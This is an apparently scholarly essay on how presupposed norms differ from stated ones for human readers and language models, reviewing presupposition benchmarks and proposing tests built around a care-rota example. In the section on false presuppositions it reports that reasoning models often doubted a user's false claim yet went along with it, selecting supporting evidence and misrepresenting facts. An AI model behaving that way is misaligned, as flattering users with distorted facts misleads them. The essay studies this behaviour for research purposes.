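An assistant that puts only a daughter's name on a care rota may have picked up the norm that daughters provide care from its training texts or from the request itself. A user who asks "Which days should my sister do?" presupposes that the sister will do some, and an assistant that answers "Mondays and Thursdays" accepts this, whatever it learned in training. To separate the influence of training from that of the request, a researcher needs to know how readers treat presupposed content in the text they are reading. Psychologists have studied this in people since the 1970s, but work on language models is much more recent.

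### What a change of wording does to people

For *Eyewitness Testimony* (1975), Elizabeth Loftus and Guido Zanni showed 100 students a short film of a car accident and then gave them a questionnaire. Half the students got questions like "Did you see a broken headlight?" and the other half got "Did you see the broken headlight?", which presupposes that there was one. When asked about things that never appeared in the film, students said they had seen them 15% of the time if the question used "the" and 7% of the time if it used "a". Those who got "a" were also more than twice as likely to answer "I don't know". The presupposition about doubled the rate of false reports, although most students who read "the" still did not make one.

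*"Girls Are as Good as Boys at Math" Implies That Boys Are Probably Better* (Chestnut and Markman, 2018) examined an implication closer to a value than to a plain fact. Adults read a summary of real evidence that girls and boys do equally well at maths, which compared either girls to boys or boys to girls. Readers credited the group named second with more natural ability, because the comparison makes that group the standard that the other has reached. A further experiment found the same for verbal ability. But when asked directly, people said such sentences favoured neither sex. Readers had absorbed a message close to the opposite of what the sentence stated, without being able to identify it.

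In *Cultural Transmission of Social Essentialism* (2012), Marjorie Rhodes, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Christina Tworek showed four-year-olds and adults a picture book about Zarpies, an invented kind of people who varied in sex, race and age. Some participants heard generics, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", while others heard about individuals, as in "This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs". The generics made both children and adults more likely to think of Zarpies as a fundamentally distinct kind of people whose traits come from birth. In a third study, the researchers led parents to hold this view, and the parents then used more generics when they talked about Zarpies with their children. Parents can therefore pass on the view through generics without ever stating it.

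None of these three experiments compares a presupposed claim with the same claim stated outright. Dieter Thoma and colleagues made that comparison in a 2023 paper whose title gives the result, *Presuppositions Are More Persuasive than Assertions if Addressees Accommodate Them*. A listener who interrupts to say "Hey, wait a minute" has not been persuaded, and listeners are most likely to accommodate claims they already find believable. The result therefore supports Langton's view that presupposing a practice can work better than asserting it, but it gives no reason to think that every listener will accept every presupposed norm.

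### Less scrutiny, and why training is different

The usual explanation is that people check presupposed content less carefully than asserted content. The best-known evidence is a trick question that Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson studied in *From Words to Meaning* (1981): "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Most people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. In *Moses Strikes Again* (1988), Serge Brédart and Karin Modolo found that people notice the same mistake more often when the sentence draws attention to the name, as in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind".

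Inattention explains the other experiments less well. A witness who reads "the broken headlight" may notice the word "the" and reason that whoever wrote the questionnaire must know there was one. A child who hears that Zarpies are scared of ladybugs may suppose that the adult knows what Zarpies are like. Both would be trusting the speaker, which Heck thought accommodation alone left out. Experiments that only count how many people end up with a belief can't show whether those people trusted the speaker or weren't paying attention.

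The inattention account doesn't apply to language model training. It assumes that readers check some claims and let others through, but training checks no claims, and the loss formula treats asserted and presupposed tokens alike. A token that the model gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave 1% adds 4.6, wherever they appear in the sentence. A surprising word in a presupposed clause therefore produces a larger correction than a predictable word in an assertion.

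Presupposed norms could still affect a model differently from stated ones, but only because of differences in the texts. Writers who state a norm often argue for it, and other writers reply, so a model trained on these texts learns that people dispute the norm. Writers who presuppose a norm usually continue the story without discussing it, and a model trained on their texts learns to do the same. The trust explanation also has a rough counterpart in training, since inferring what a writer takes for granted helps a model predict what comes next. Neither point shows which kind of text would change a model's own advice more.

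Some evidence indicates that models can learn from text alone what particular words imply. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 models short stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it, sometimes while the first is away. Each story ended with an unfinished sentence about where the first character "thinks" the object is or where he goes to look for it. People often use "thinks" for mistaken beliefs, which makes it the opposite of a presupposition trigger like "realises". Both models and human readers leaned further towards attributing a false belief to the character after "thinks" than after "looks". The effect in people was no larger than in many of the models, so exposure to language could be enough to produce it. The results don't support the same conclusion about keeping track of what the character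 had seen. People chose the right place about 83% of the time, the best models 74.5%, and the average model 56%.

### Early benchmarks

Researchers first tested models on presupposition through *natural language inference*, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) used templates to generate more than 25,000 sentence pairs for *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* In a typical item, the model must decide whether "Did Jo's cat yawn?" implies that Jo has a cat. They mainly tested BERT, a 2018 Google model that learned by filling in missing words, after training it further on a large general collection of inference examples.

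That collection contained almost no examples of presupposition. When three linguists reviewed 200 of its sentence pairs, at least two of them agreed on a presupposition in only eight. BERT nevertheless handled several triggers well. It always inferred that Jo has a cat from a sentence about Jo's cat. When a sentence was negated or turned into a question, BERT still inferred its presupposition at least 80% of the time, counting only cases where it had identified the presupposition in the plain sentence and had shown that it could handle the negation or question correctly. However, it almost never drew inferences about number, such as that "both flowers" means there were exactly two.

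Jeretič and colleagues suggest an explanation that is directly relevant to how models absorb unstated values. If BERT did not learn these inferences from the inference examples, it probably learned them in its original training on ordinary text. People write such text assuming that readers will fill in the gaps, and this may leave patterns from which a model can recover what the writers assumed. The researchers offer this only as speculation, and one of their own results gives reason for caution. A very crude model that ignored word order did at least as well as BERT on items where the presupposition survives. Word order seldom affects whether a presupposition survives, so a model can get many such items right by detecting "Jo's cat" in the sentence and ignoring nearly everything else.

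Presuppositions are harder to judge in real sentences. For *NOPE*, Parrish, Schuster and colleagues (2021) collected 1,279 passages of American English covering ten types of trigger. They wrote a negated version of each, or an un-negated version if the original was already negated. Five people rated how likely each presupposition was to be true. Most presuppositions held in both versions, but some did not. For example, people judged that a man who burst into tears had not been crying before, but they were less sure when they read that he *didn't* burst into tears. The two strongest models agreed with people about 90% of the time when the presupposition held in both versions. When it held only in the un-negated sentence, they were right about the negated one just 32% of the time. The models had learned how triggers normally behave, and applied that rule even where people would have seen an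 exception.

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested *conversational implicature* with 600 short exchanges in which an indirect reply means yes or no. In one, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he says that he has to work. A model passes if it gives a higher probability to "which means no" than to "which means yes". People averaged 86%, and guessing would give 50%.

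| Model | Kind of training | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | Base model | 58% | 69% |
| Cohere (52 billion) | Base model | 59% | 65% |
| Flan-T5 (11 billion) | One instruction for each dataset | 61% | 62% |
| Cohere command (52 billion) | A separate instruction for each example | 60% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | A separate instruction for each example | 82% | 82% |

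GPT-4 reached 86.5%, the human average, when the prompt showed it how to reason step by step. The strong models differed from the weak ones mainly in how they were fine-tuned. Models fine-tuned on varied instructions, each written for a single example, did better than both models fine-tuned on one instruction per dataset and larger base models. The cleanest comparison is between the two Cohere models, because one is an instruction-tuned version of the other.

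That comparison also shows that a low score can be misleading. The two Cohere models look the same without examples but are ten points apart with five. When Ruis and colleagues repeated the test on the tuned model with random labels on the examples, its score did not fall, so the examples were evidently teaching it the format of the task and not the meaning of indirect replies. A base model's near-chance score may likewise understate its ability. Anyone who uses questions of this kind to compare a model's values before and after tuning risks mistaking improved test-taking for a change in values.

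### Conditionals and cancelled hints

By 2026 researchers had moved on to sentences that theories of presupposition disagree about. Under Karttunen's rule, "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife" presupposes only that if Theo hates sonnets, he has a wife, but nearly everyone who hears it concludes that Theo is married. Linguists call this mismatch the *proviso problem*.

*Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2026) found that two small models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, matched human judgments on every original sentence. The researchers then changed the phrase containing the trigger so that the conclusion no longer followed. For example, "If Nadia attends the conference, she'll never watch *Titanic* again" does not imply that Nadia has seen *Star Wars*. Even after fine-tuning on conditional sentences, all four models tested treated the conclusion as following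 in more than 96% of such cases with "again". Their answers depended mainly on the presence and position of the trigger, and little on the words that came with it. The largest model had about a billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about current assistants, but it does show how a model can give the same answer as people without making the same inference.

*Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, including GPT-5. It asked 120 people and four models to rate from 0 to 7 how likely a presupposition was to be true, for 90 sentences. Some of the "if" clauses were relevant to the presupposition ("If Jack is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit") and others were not ("If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit"). People gave lower ratings when the clause was irrelevant, especially for unusual possessions. GPT-5 gave a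 6 both to Jack having a wetsuit and to Sara having one. Its average rating was higher after irrelevant clauses (6.5) than after relevant ones (5.8).

The researchers count this against GPT-5, but it may not be a mistake. On the account they start from, a listener who sees no connection between liking coffee and owning a wetsuit should conclude that Sara has one. For Jack, the listener may conclude only that if he is a diver, he has one. The account therefore predicts a higher rating for Sara, which is what GPT-5 gave. People may instead have been rating how likely a diver is to own a wetsuit, or may have found the sentence about Sara so odd that they stopped trusting it.

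The two smaller models, with seven and eight billion parameters, ranked the sentences more like people did. But their written reasoning met only about 40% of a checklist drawn from linguistic theory, while GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash met just over 60%. Another model graded the reasoning and agreed with human experts on 79% of the judgments in a sample. Azin and colleagues add that a high score may reflect skill at explaining an answer after the fact. A model's account of what a sentence takes for granted is therefore weak evidence of how the sentence affected its answer.

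In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow a speaker who hints at something and then takes it back. In one exchange, someone offers to help and is told that a friend was looking for a person to do a job, then that the job must be done by now. The 271 items included invented dialogues, newspaper passages and real telephone conversations. On the invented dialogues, people recognised the hint in 91% of cases and the best model, GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning, in 81%. On the telephone conversations, people recognised it in 78% and the best model in 60%, and every other model in the main comparison did worse than chance.

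Models were better at noticing that a speaker had withdrawn something. On the telephone conversations, the best model lowered its estimate of the hinted claim 84% of the time, against 92% for people. Recognising the hint and then revising it was much harder, at 40% against 72% for people. GPT-5.4 kept its view 96% of the time after an irrelevant remark, but revised it in the right direction only 32% of the time after a remark that supported or undermined the hint. Part of that weakness may come from how the researchers measured its confidence. They asked it ten times and counted the "true" answers, so if all ten were "true", a supporting remark could not raise the count.

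A control in the same study matters more for studying values. The researchers removed the conversation and asked the models whether the hinted claim was true. Two large models still got every item right in the set where "some" hints at "not all". They could have passed the original test without using the speaker's words, because the answers they gave without the conversation happened to match what the speaker implied. The test also checks only the hinted conclusion, which a model can drop while keeping the premise, as in the example of the sister in Canada.

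### When the presupposition is false

Comprehension tests measure whether a model can identify what a sentence presupposes. When a user's question presupposes something, the model has to choose whether to accept it or object. This choice is easiest to study with factual presuppositions, because researchers know which ones are false.

*LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) tests language models on 1,104 questions in German about politicians appearing at rival parties' conferences. One question was whether the audience applauded when a left-wing politician stopped her magic show at the conference of the far-right AfD. GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition in 84% of its answers and accepted it in 10%. Llama 3 (eight billion parameters) rejected it in 16% and accepted it in 50%, and the rest of its answers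 were too vague to classify. Mistral's seven-billion-parameter model accepted it in 92%.

Plausibility affected the results much more than the choice of trigger, which made little consistent difference. GPT-4o accepted 18% of the presuppositions about ordinary conference activities, such as giving a speech, but only 2% of those about unlikely ones, such as karaoke. It also accepted 20% when the two parties were both on the left, compared with 5% when they were at opposite ends of the spectrum. People also accommodate plausible content more readily. If this pattern extends to norms, models are most likely to accept without comment the presupposed norms that their training texts make seem ordinary. However, Sieker and colleagues did not test norms. They also did not put their questions to people. They expected people to object, but the Moses question is a reason to doubt that people always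 would.

Newer models that write out their reasoning before answering do somewhat better. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into questions with five degrees of pressure. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. The table gives the share of false claims that two of these models left unchallenged at each degree of pressure.

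| How the user brings up the false claim | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether it is true | 16% | 21% |
| Has heard it and asks for more | 21% | 31% |
| Calls it widely accepted and asks for evidence | 24% | 37% |
| Asks for help with an article confirming it | 30% | 50% |
| Demands a report confirming it | 41% | 70% |

The first row is a baseline for the others. Users there only ask whether a false claim is true, which presupposes nothing, and the models still miss about a fifth of the false claims, presumably because they don't know the facts. About two thirds of Gemini's failures in the third row could have the same cause. The lower rows also mix presupposition with assertion, as when a user calls a claim "widely accepted", and with orders, as when a user demands a report. The study therefore shows that models yield to pressure, but not how much of that pressure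 comes from presupposition.

Inattention can't fully explain these models' behaviour. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 cases in which a model had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed doubt in its reasoning before going along with the user. In 43%, the model selected evidence for the claim in its reasoning, left out evidence against it or misrepresented facts. Someone who answers "two" to the Moses question hasn't noticed the problem. Because these models often expressed doubt and still gave the answer the question seemed to call for, their behaviour is closer to flattery than to a lapse of attention.

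Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that having a model list a question's presuppositions and check them before it answers tends to make matters worse. Methods that caught more false presuppositions also "corrected" more true ones, and the main problem was the checking step. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash worked from memory to check presuppositions in questions about cancer, it rejected 93% of the false ones but accepted only 33% of the true ones. With web search, on simple artificial questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, it rejected 94% of the false ones and accepted 76% of the true ones.

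Most questions rest on true presuppositions, so the second kind of error dominates. Wang and colleagues went through 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and judged that about 13 contained a false one. With that mix, the checker that rejects 93% and accepts 33% would be right about

0.13 × 93% + 0.87 × 33% ≈ 41%

of the time. The better one would be right about 79% of the time, and a checker that approved everything would score 87%. The sum treats all errors as equally bad, which they aren't. Letting a false belief about cancer treatment stand can do far more harm than questioning a true one, and the proportion of false beliefs may be higher among patients. But across the four benchmarks in the study, simply answering the question gave the best results overall.

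Norms would be even harder to check. A model can look up whether a politician gave a speech, but no document settles whether the sister in "Which days should my sister do?" ought to do any. She may have volunteered, or the family may have agreed on it after a long argument. An assistant that asks about the brother might be raising something nobody had considered, or it might be meddling. An assistant's silence is therefore poor evidence that it shares the user's norm.

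### What a reading test can show

A model can understand a presupposition without having absorbed it. If asked what "Ana realised that looking after her father was her job" takes for granted, a good model will answer that the job was Ana's. An anthropologist who thinks the arrangement unjust would give the same answer. Understanding the sentence requires knowing how "realise" works, and perhaps knowing that some families expect daughters to look after their parents, but it doesn't require any tendency to assign that work to daughters.

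A model that fails a reading test may still have absorbed the norm. The base models that Ruis and colleagues tested performed close to chance at saying what "I have to work" meant, yet they had learned from enormous amounts of text in which people decline invitations that way. A model could also be unable to explain why "I have a sister" answers a question about who will look after an old man, and still write story after story in which the daughter moves home. Absorbing a pattern and reporting on it are separate abilities, and instruction tuning seems to improve the second.

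Reading tests are more useful for studying values when the researcher removes the text that would imply the answer. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the conversation from their test to check whether models' answers depended on it. A model that still answers correctly is a problem for a comprehension test but useful for a study of values. Suppose a model is told that an old man needs care and has a son and a daughter, and it predicts that the daughter will provide the care. Nothing in the prompt implied this, so the expectation must have come from training, though it may still be only a forecast of what families do.

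## Designing tests that separate stated from unstated values

A test of unstated values has to distinguish a norm from a prediction of what most families do. It also has to show whether the model learns a norm only from people who assert it, or also from people who take it for granted. The norm about daughters suits such a test because a researcher can replace "daughter" with "son" and change nothing else.

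### From a norm to a set of texts

The researcher starts by writing the norm as a statement that a person could accept or reject. "Daughters should look after their fathers" is too broad, because people who think all children owe their parents care would agree with it. Those people would reject "Daughters, not sons, should look after their fathers."

It also helps to write down claims close to the norm, since the test will have to rule them out. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations* (Friedman, Benkler and colleagues, 2024) sorts what texts convey into observations, which report something as a fact; evaluations, which judge something; and agendas, which promote what should or shouldn't happen. The norm is an agenda in these terms, while "Daughters do most of the nursing" is an observation that a model could learn without learning the norm.

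The next job is to write the texts, keeping the vocabulary as constant as possible.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Stated | Ana realised that her father was ill. Daughters, not sons, should look after their fathers. |
| Presupposed | Ana realised that daughters, not sons, should look after their fathers. Her father was ill. |
| Control for both | Ana realised that her father was ill. Should daughters, not sons, look after their fathers? |
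| Implied | Ana realised that her father was ill. Who should look after him? He had a daughter. |
| Control for the implied version | Ana realised that her father was ill. He had a daughter. Who should look after him? |

The stated and presupposed versions and their control contain the same fifteen words, so any difference in their effects must come from how the words are arranged. The implied version can't use the same words because it must not mention the norm, so it needs its own control. The implied version mentions the daughter after the question, as its answer. Its control mentions her before the question, which leaves the question open, although some readers may still infer the answer.

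Researchers can train separate copies of a model on different versions of the passages and compare the copies, or put the versions in prompts and compare one model's responses. Both methods need hundreds of passages, so the obvious shortcut is to have a language model write them. Liu, Dey and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can LLMs Grasp Implicit Cultural Values?* for about 1,000 stories in which a few characters chat without stating their values. They assigned each story values from public opinion surveys. GPT-4o-mini wrote the stories, GPT-4o checked that the assigned values were present and that no character contradicted them, and GPT-4o-mini reworded any line that made a value too obvious.

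The procedure was less reliable for unfashionable norms. When the assigned value was that children suffer if women go to work, a character might argue against it. GPT-4o-mini tended to keep the objection even when told to rewrite the line, so the researchers used GPT-4o for the rewriting instead. Stories meant to presuppose the norm about daughters could likewise contain objections that nobody requested.

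People checked 50 samples from the procedure and agreed with GPT-4o on 98.2% of the values it had found in a story. But they checked only whether the values were present and consistent. The paper describes no human check that the values were unstated, which matters most here.

### Why people should do the checking

A panel of readers applies the three linguistic tests described earlier to each text. The presupposed version should still imply the norm when the sentence that conveys it is negated or turned into a question, but the stated version should not.

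A language model could judge what test sentences presuppose in minutes, but its mistakes may depend on the word the researcher wants to swap. Atwell, Simons and Alikhani (2025), in *Measuring Bias and Agreement in Large Language Model Presupposition Judgments*, asked six open models to judge what survives negation and similar changes in sentences that people had already rated. All six agreed with people less when the subject of the sentence was female. Mixtral's correlation with human ratings was 0.72 for sentences with male subjects and 0.45 for those with female subjects.

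In a separate test, they changed only the subject of each sentence. GPT-3's judgments correlated with people's at 0.42 when the subject was "someone", 0.16 when it was "a man" and 0.12 when it was "a woman". People had rated only the "someone" sentences, so some of the drop may come from comparing judgments of different sentences. Agreement also varied with the type of trigger. *There is No Spoon* found that all the models it tested were sensitive to whether a sentence presupposes that something exists, but differed markedly in how strongly and systematically they responded.

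Human readers have biases too. Degen and Tonhauser (2021), in *Prior beliefs modulate projection*, found that the more likely people think a claim is, the more they take a speaker to be committed to it when it appears inside a question or a similar construction. So someone who believes daughters should do the nursing will tend to take other speakers to believe it too. The panel should include people who accept the norm and people who reject it, and the researcher should record each person's view.

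The instructions matter for the same reason. In their study of conditionals, Azin and colleagues told models to treat the speaker as honest and cooperative and to consider relevant background knowledge, using instructions based on those for people. That works for a factual question, such as who owns a wetsuit. In a study of norms, it would invite readers to supply a belief that should come from the text. It would be safer to ask readers what the writer takes for granted, whether or not they agree with it.

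Readers should give ratings instead of a yes or no. In *How Projective is Projective Content?*, Tonhauser, Beaver and Degen (2018) found that expressions differ by degrees in how well their content survives. Content survived better the less it was at issue, with a correlation of 0.85 across nine kinds of expression and 0.99 across 12 predicates.

A rating in the middle of the scale is harder to interpret. *Gradient at-issueness versus uncertainty about binary at-issueness* distinguishes content that is partly at issue from content that is either at issue or not, where the listener is unsure which the speaker intended. Average ratings can't separate these cases. Researchers can partly distinguish them by checking whether individual ratings split into two groups and by asking readers how confident they are.

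The test items need checking as well. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), nine clinicians read 576 short replies to everyday situations without knowing which of six beliefs about oneself each reply was meant to express. On average, they identified the intended belief 79.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing. They rarely mixed up a positive belief with its negative counterpart, but often confused feeling worthless with feeling unlovable. Readers of the test about daughters might similarly confuse a norm that women should do the caring with one that applies only to daughters.

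### Five measures

**A direct question** is the easiest measure to use. The researcher asks, for example, how far the model agrees that daughters, not sons, should look after their fathers. Many such questions come from the World Values Survey, which polls people in dozens of countries. *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (2024) used 237 fill-in-the-blank sentences based on the survey, a format that also works for models that can't reliably answer questions. Direct questions miss any norm that a model applies but doesn't endorse, just as they missed the effect of a sentence about maths on readers who denied that it favoured either sex.

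A test can measure which of two continuations a model favors, without asking for its opinion. After "His daughter moved in to nurse him", the choices could be "and they spent their evenings playing cards", which treats the arrangement as ordinary, and "because nobody else was free to come", which explains it. A model that has learned the norm that daughters nurse their parents should favor the first continuation more strongly for a daughter than for a son. This test can miss a norm that appears only when the model gives advice, and a continuation can score well just because it is a common phrase.

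A task that never mentions the norm, such as drawing up a care rota for a man with a son and a daughter, comes closer to ordinary use. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) compares how people and models complete such tasks. Its researchers knew of no representative set of everyday tasks, so they gathered ideas from news articles, academic work and 500 Reddit threads, and brainstormed with a dozen colleagues. Tasks chosen because they might bring out a value can reveal a tendency, but not how often users encounter it. A rota can also assign the daughter more care for another reason, such as the prompt mentioning her first. Half the prompts should therefore mention the son first, and the two should have the same job and live equally close to their father.

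The norms presupposed in a model's own writing are harder to count. A researcher might ask for 500 stories about an ill father and have readers look for phrases such as "even his son helped". Automatic searches often look for more explicit statements. *Values in the Wild* (2025) instructed a model extracting users' values from conversations to focus on what the user "explicitly states" and to exclude people who merely ask for information without making a value judgment. Under those instructions, "Which days should my sister do?" would probably count as expressing no value. Even careful readers can miss a norm that seldom comes up or mistake a character's norm for the narrator's.

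The last measure is **whether the model challenges a question that presupposes the norm**. A user asks "Which days should my sister do?" and the researcher records whether the model mentions the brother. Failing to mention him is weak evidence on its own, so the researcher also tests "Which days should my brother do?" and records whether the model mentions the sister. If the model mentions the sister more often than it mentioned the brother, it treats the brother's work as the arrangement that needs questioning.

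Sathyanathan and colleagues show how to score this at scale. They had a second model label each answer as agreeing with the user's claim, disagreeing or neutral, and compared about 400 of the labels with the majority view of three people. Agreement was high (0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect). They also found that models that reason before answering gave fewer neutral answers. In a test of norms, a rise in challenges could therefore mean only that a newer model is more likely to take sides, which is another reason to ask about both siblings.

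Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, put a comparison of this type into a formula. They added opposite nudges to the same question, such as "It is certainly the case" and "It is certainly not the case", and calculated

S = log₁₀ [(P(yes | nudge towards yes) + τ) / (P(yes | nudge towards no) + τ)]

P is the share of questions the model answers with "yes", and τ, set to one millionth, prevents division by zero. A model that answers "yes" to 60% of questions after one nudge and 30% after the other scores log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. A score of zero means either that the nudges made no difference or that the model always gives the same answer, so Bhalla and Gligorić also checked that their models gave a mixture of answers.

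The formula can produce exaggerated scores. One model scored 5.97 in a test on 500 questions, which is possible only if it never gave the reference answer after the opposing nudge. The size of the score then depends mainly on the choice of τ. A simple difference between percentages avoids this problem. The nudges are also mostly stated opinions, although the study calls them presuppositions. The two questions about the rota are a better test of a norm that the user takes for granted.

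### Scoring a continuation

A researcher can find out which of two continuations a model favours from the probabilities it gives their tokens, without asking it to write anything. The usual score for a reply *r* of *n* tokens, after a context *c*, is

score(r | c) = (1/n) Σ log p(r_t | c, r_1, …, r_{t−1})

The sum covers all *n* tokens. If a reply has four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, their natural logarithms add up to about −5.30, and dividing by four gives a score of −1.32. Without this division, long replies would be at a disadvantage, because each extra token can only lower the sum. Scores nearer zero mean the reply is more likely under the model.

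Suppose that the two continuations about the sick father are each eight tokens long. The scores below are invented.

| Who moved in to nurse him | Score of "playing cards" | Score of "nobody else was free" | Preference for playing cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| His daughter | −2.10 | −2.45 | 0.35 |
| His son | −2.25 | −2.40 | 0.15 |

The model prefers the card game in both cases, perhaps because families in stories often play cards. This preference says nothing about daughters. What matters is how much stronger it is for the daughter:

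0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20

This calculation is a *difference in differences*. It cancels anything that makes one continuation more likely by the same amount for both children. Over eight tokens, 0.20 per token adds up to 1.6, and e^1.6 is about 5, so the odds of the card game over the explanation are about five times as high for the daughter as for the son.

The model may have had some of this tendency before it saw the researcher's texts. To measure what presupposing the norm added, the researcher trains one copy of the model on the presupposed version and another on its control. If the figure is 0.20 for the first copy and 0.12 for the second, the presupposition accounts for the difference of 0.08. Repeating the subtraction with a copy trained on the stated version would show whether stating the norm has a bigger effect.

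The items so far don't separate a norm from a forecast, because a model that merely expects daughters to do the nursing might also be less likely to explain why they do it. A second set of items, in which the child stays at the office, can help. The model completes each sentence with either "and felt guilty about it" or "and rang on Sundays". A model that has learned that daughters should help would be expected to pick guilt more often for daughters than for sons, while there is little reason to expect this from a model that has learned only that daughters usually help. The result could also mean that the model has learned only that daughters in stories feel guilty, but that is much closer to learning the norm than learning who usually moves in.

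One pair of sentences could give almost any result by chance, so the calculation needs many families, names and illnesses, and several training runs. The apparent precision can depend heavily on what is resampled. Wu and colleagues reported that training a small model on reactions written from one belief made it choose that belief 14.4 percentage points more often on kinds of question not covered in training. Resampling only the questions gave a 95% interval of 10.5 to 18.5 points. When they also resampled the trained copies of the model, one for each belief, the interval widened to 6.7 to 24.6 points.

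### Scoring a passage against a statement it never makes

Researchers can't use ready-made continuations to score a long answer that the model has written itself, so they have adapted natural language inference, the two-text task described earlier. *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism* (2023) uses a model's answer as the first text and a statement based on the World Values Survey as the second. A version of RoBERTa trained on pairs of texts labelled for values then scores the pair 1 if the answer *resonates* with the statement, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if the two conflict.

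Suppose an assistant tells a worried user, "Ring your sister first. Your brother may be able to help with the bills." A good program should score this answer 1 for "Daughters, not sons, should look after their fathers", even though the assistant never says this. The 2023 method also scores each answer against an inverted statement, here "Sons should look after their fathers as much as daughters do", which should get −1. The second score is useful because an answer such as "Every family has to work this out for itself" might conflict with both statements. A researcher who looked only at the first score would wrongly conclude that the assistant favours equal duties.

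The method then combines the scores into a position on a scale from traditional to secular values. The position is a weighted sum, with each statement's weight taken from Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel's statistical analysis of the survey. The study also placed survey respondents of eight nationalities on this scale. A single position makes it easy to compare a model with a country, but it hides individual norms, since a model that is traditional about daughters and secular about God could end up in the middle.

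In their later version, Friedman and colleagues trained a program on 19,804 pairs of texts and statements. It scored 0.97 out of 1 on test pairs from a collection built for this purpose, and 0.78 and 0.71 on two sets of tweets labelled for the writer's stance. The tweet scores beat those of earlier competition winners, but the drop suggests that the program is less reliable on writing unlike most of its training examples.

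A second model looks for values that no survey asks about. It reads a passage, lists the observations, evaluations and agendas in it, and notes whether the author or somebody else holds each one. That would help when a character has norms the narrator doesn't share. Judges who rated the lists could not tell which came from people and which from models, though the test set had only 32 passages.

Friedman and colleagues tried the combination on 50 interviews in which mothers in India discussed why a woman might feed her newborn colostrum (the thick first breast milk) or cow's milk. The two sides disagreed about whether colostrum was healthy, but both treated cow's milk as clean. Starting from the text can therefore help researchers find assumptions that opponents share and have no reason to argue about. A fixed list of statements includes these assumptions only if its compiler thought of them.

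However, the resonance score doesn't distinguish stated norms from presupposed ones. "Daughters, not sons, should look after their fathers" and "Even his son came to wash him" should both resonate with the norm, though only the first states it. Friedman and colleagues call the extracted values "plausible value implications" and warn against attributing them to authors. A researcher can use the program to find promising passages and then have people apply the linguistic tests. The researcher can also quickly check the program on the five versions of the text about Ana. If it gives the stated norm and the question about it the same score, it is responding to the vocabulary.

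### Other explanations for a difference

Word frequency is the most obvious confound. "Daughter" and "nurse" may occur together so often that a model links them whatever writers think about duty. Researchers can partly correct for this by matching vocabulary, swapping "daughter" with "son", and comparing each continuation's score with its score after a neutral opening, such as "This is what happened next".

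That last correction, subtracting each reply's score after a neutral opening, can change a test's conclusion. In one eight-billion-parameter model, Wu and colleagues found a shift of more than 20 points towards the belief they had trained. After the subtraction, the shift fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured that belief over others. Training had made such replies more likely almost regardless of the situation. A belief about oneself may work that way, but the effect of a norm about daughters should depend on whether the story includes a daughter.

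Overlap between the training texts and the test is a related danger. Vocabulary was also a confound in an animal welfare experiment described in the next section. Wu and colleagues sorted their test questions by how much more closely the expected reply resembled the training text than the other replies did. Answers shifted by 39 points in the third of questions where this difference was largest and by 15 points in the third where it was smallest. Resemblance seems to have increased the effect without producing all of it.

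Researchers can mistake a change in tone for a learned value. If every story about a daughter who nurses her father is tender and every control story is flat, a model trained on the first set may only become warmer, and warmer answers may mention daughters more often. Even neutral training can shift a model's tone. When Wu and colleagues trained three models on emotionally neutral replies, the models chose replies expressing a sense of worth 14 to 24 points more often than before. Researchers can separate tone from the norm that daughters should care for their parents by writing some of the stories bitterly. A story in which the daughter resents the job but never doubts that it is hers presupposes the norm as firmly as a tender story does.

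Refusals make the result depend on how the researcher counts them. Suppose a model is asked a direct question about a norm 100 times, and it agrees 40 times, disagrees 10 times and declines to give an opinion 50 times. It agrees in 40% of all its answers, but in 80% of those where it takes a side. Counting refusals as neutral would also make them look like considered middle positions. It is better to report refusals separately and check whether the model refuses more often when asked about one sex than the other. Scoring prewritten continuations avoids refusals, but it may detect a tendency that never appears in the assistant's replies to users.

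**An assigned role** can supply the norm by itself. A model told to write as a village priest in 1890 should sound as though it holds the norms of that role. The effect of training can also depend on the role. Wu and colleagues trained their models to reply as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. When they dropped that role, or told the models to be helpful assistants, between 44% and 88% of the shift remained. A test should therefore include the role that users meet and at least one run with no role.

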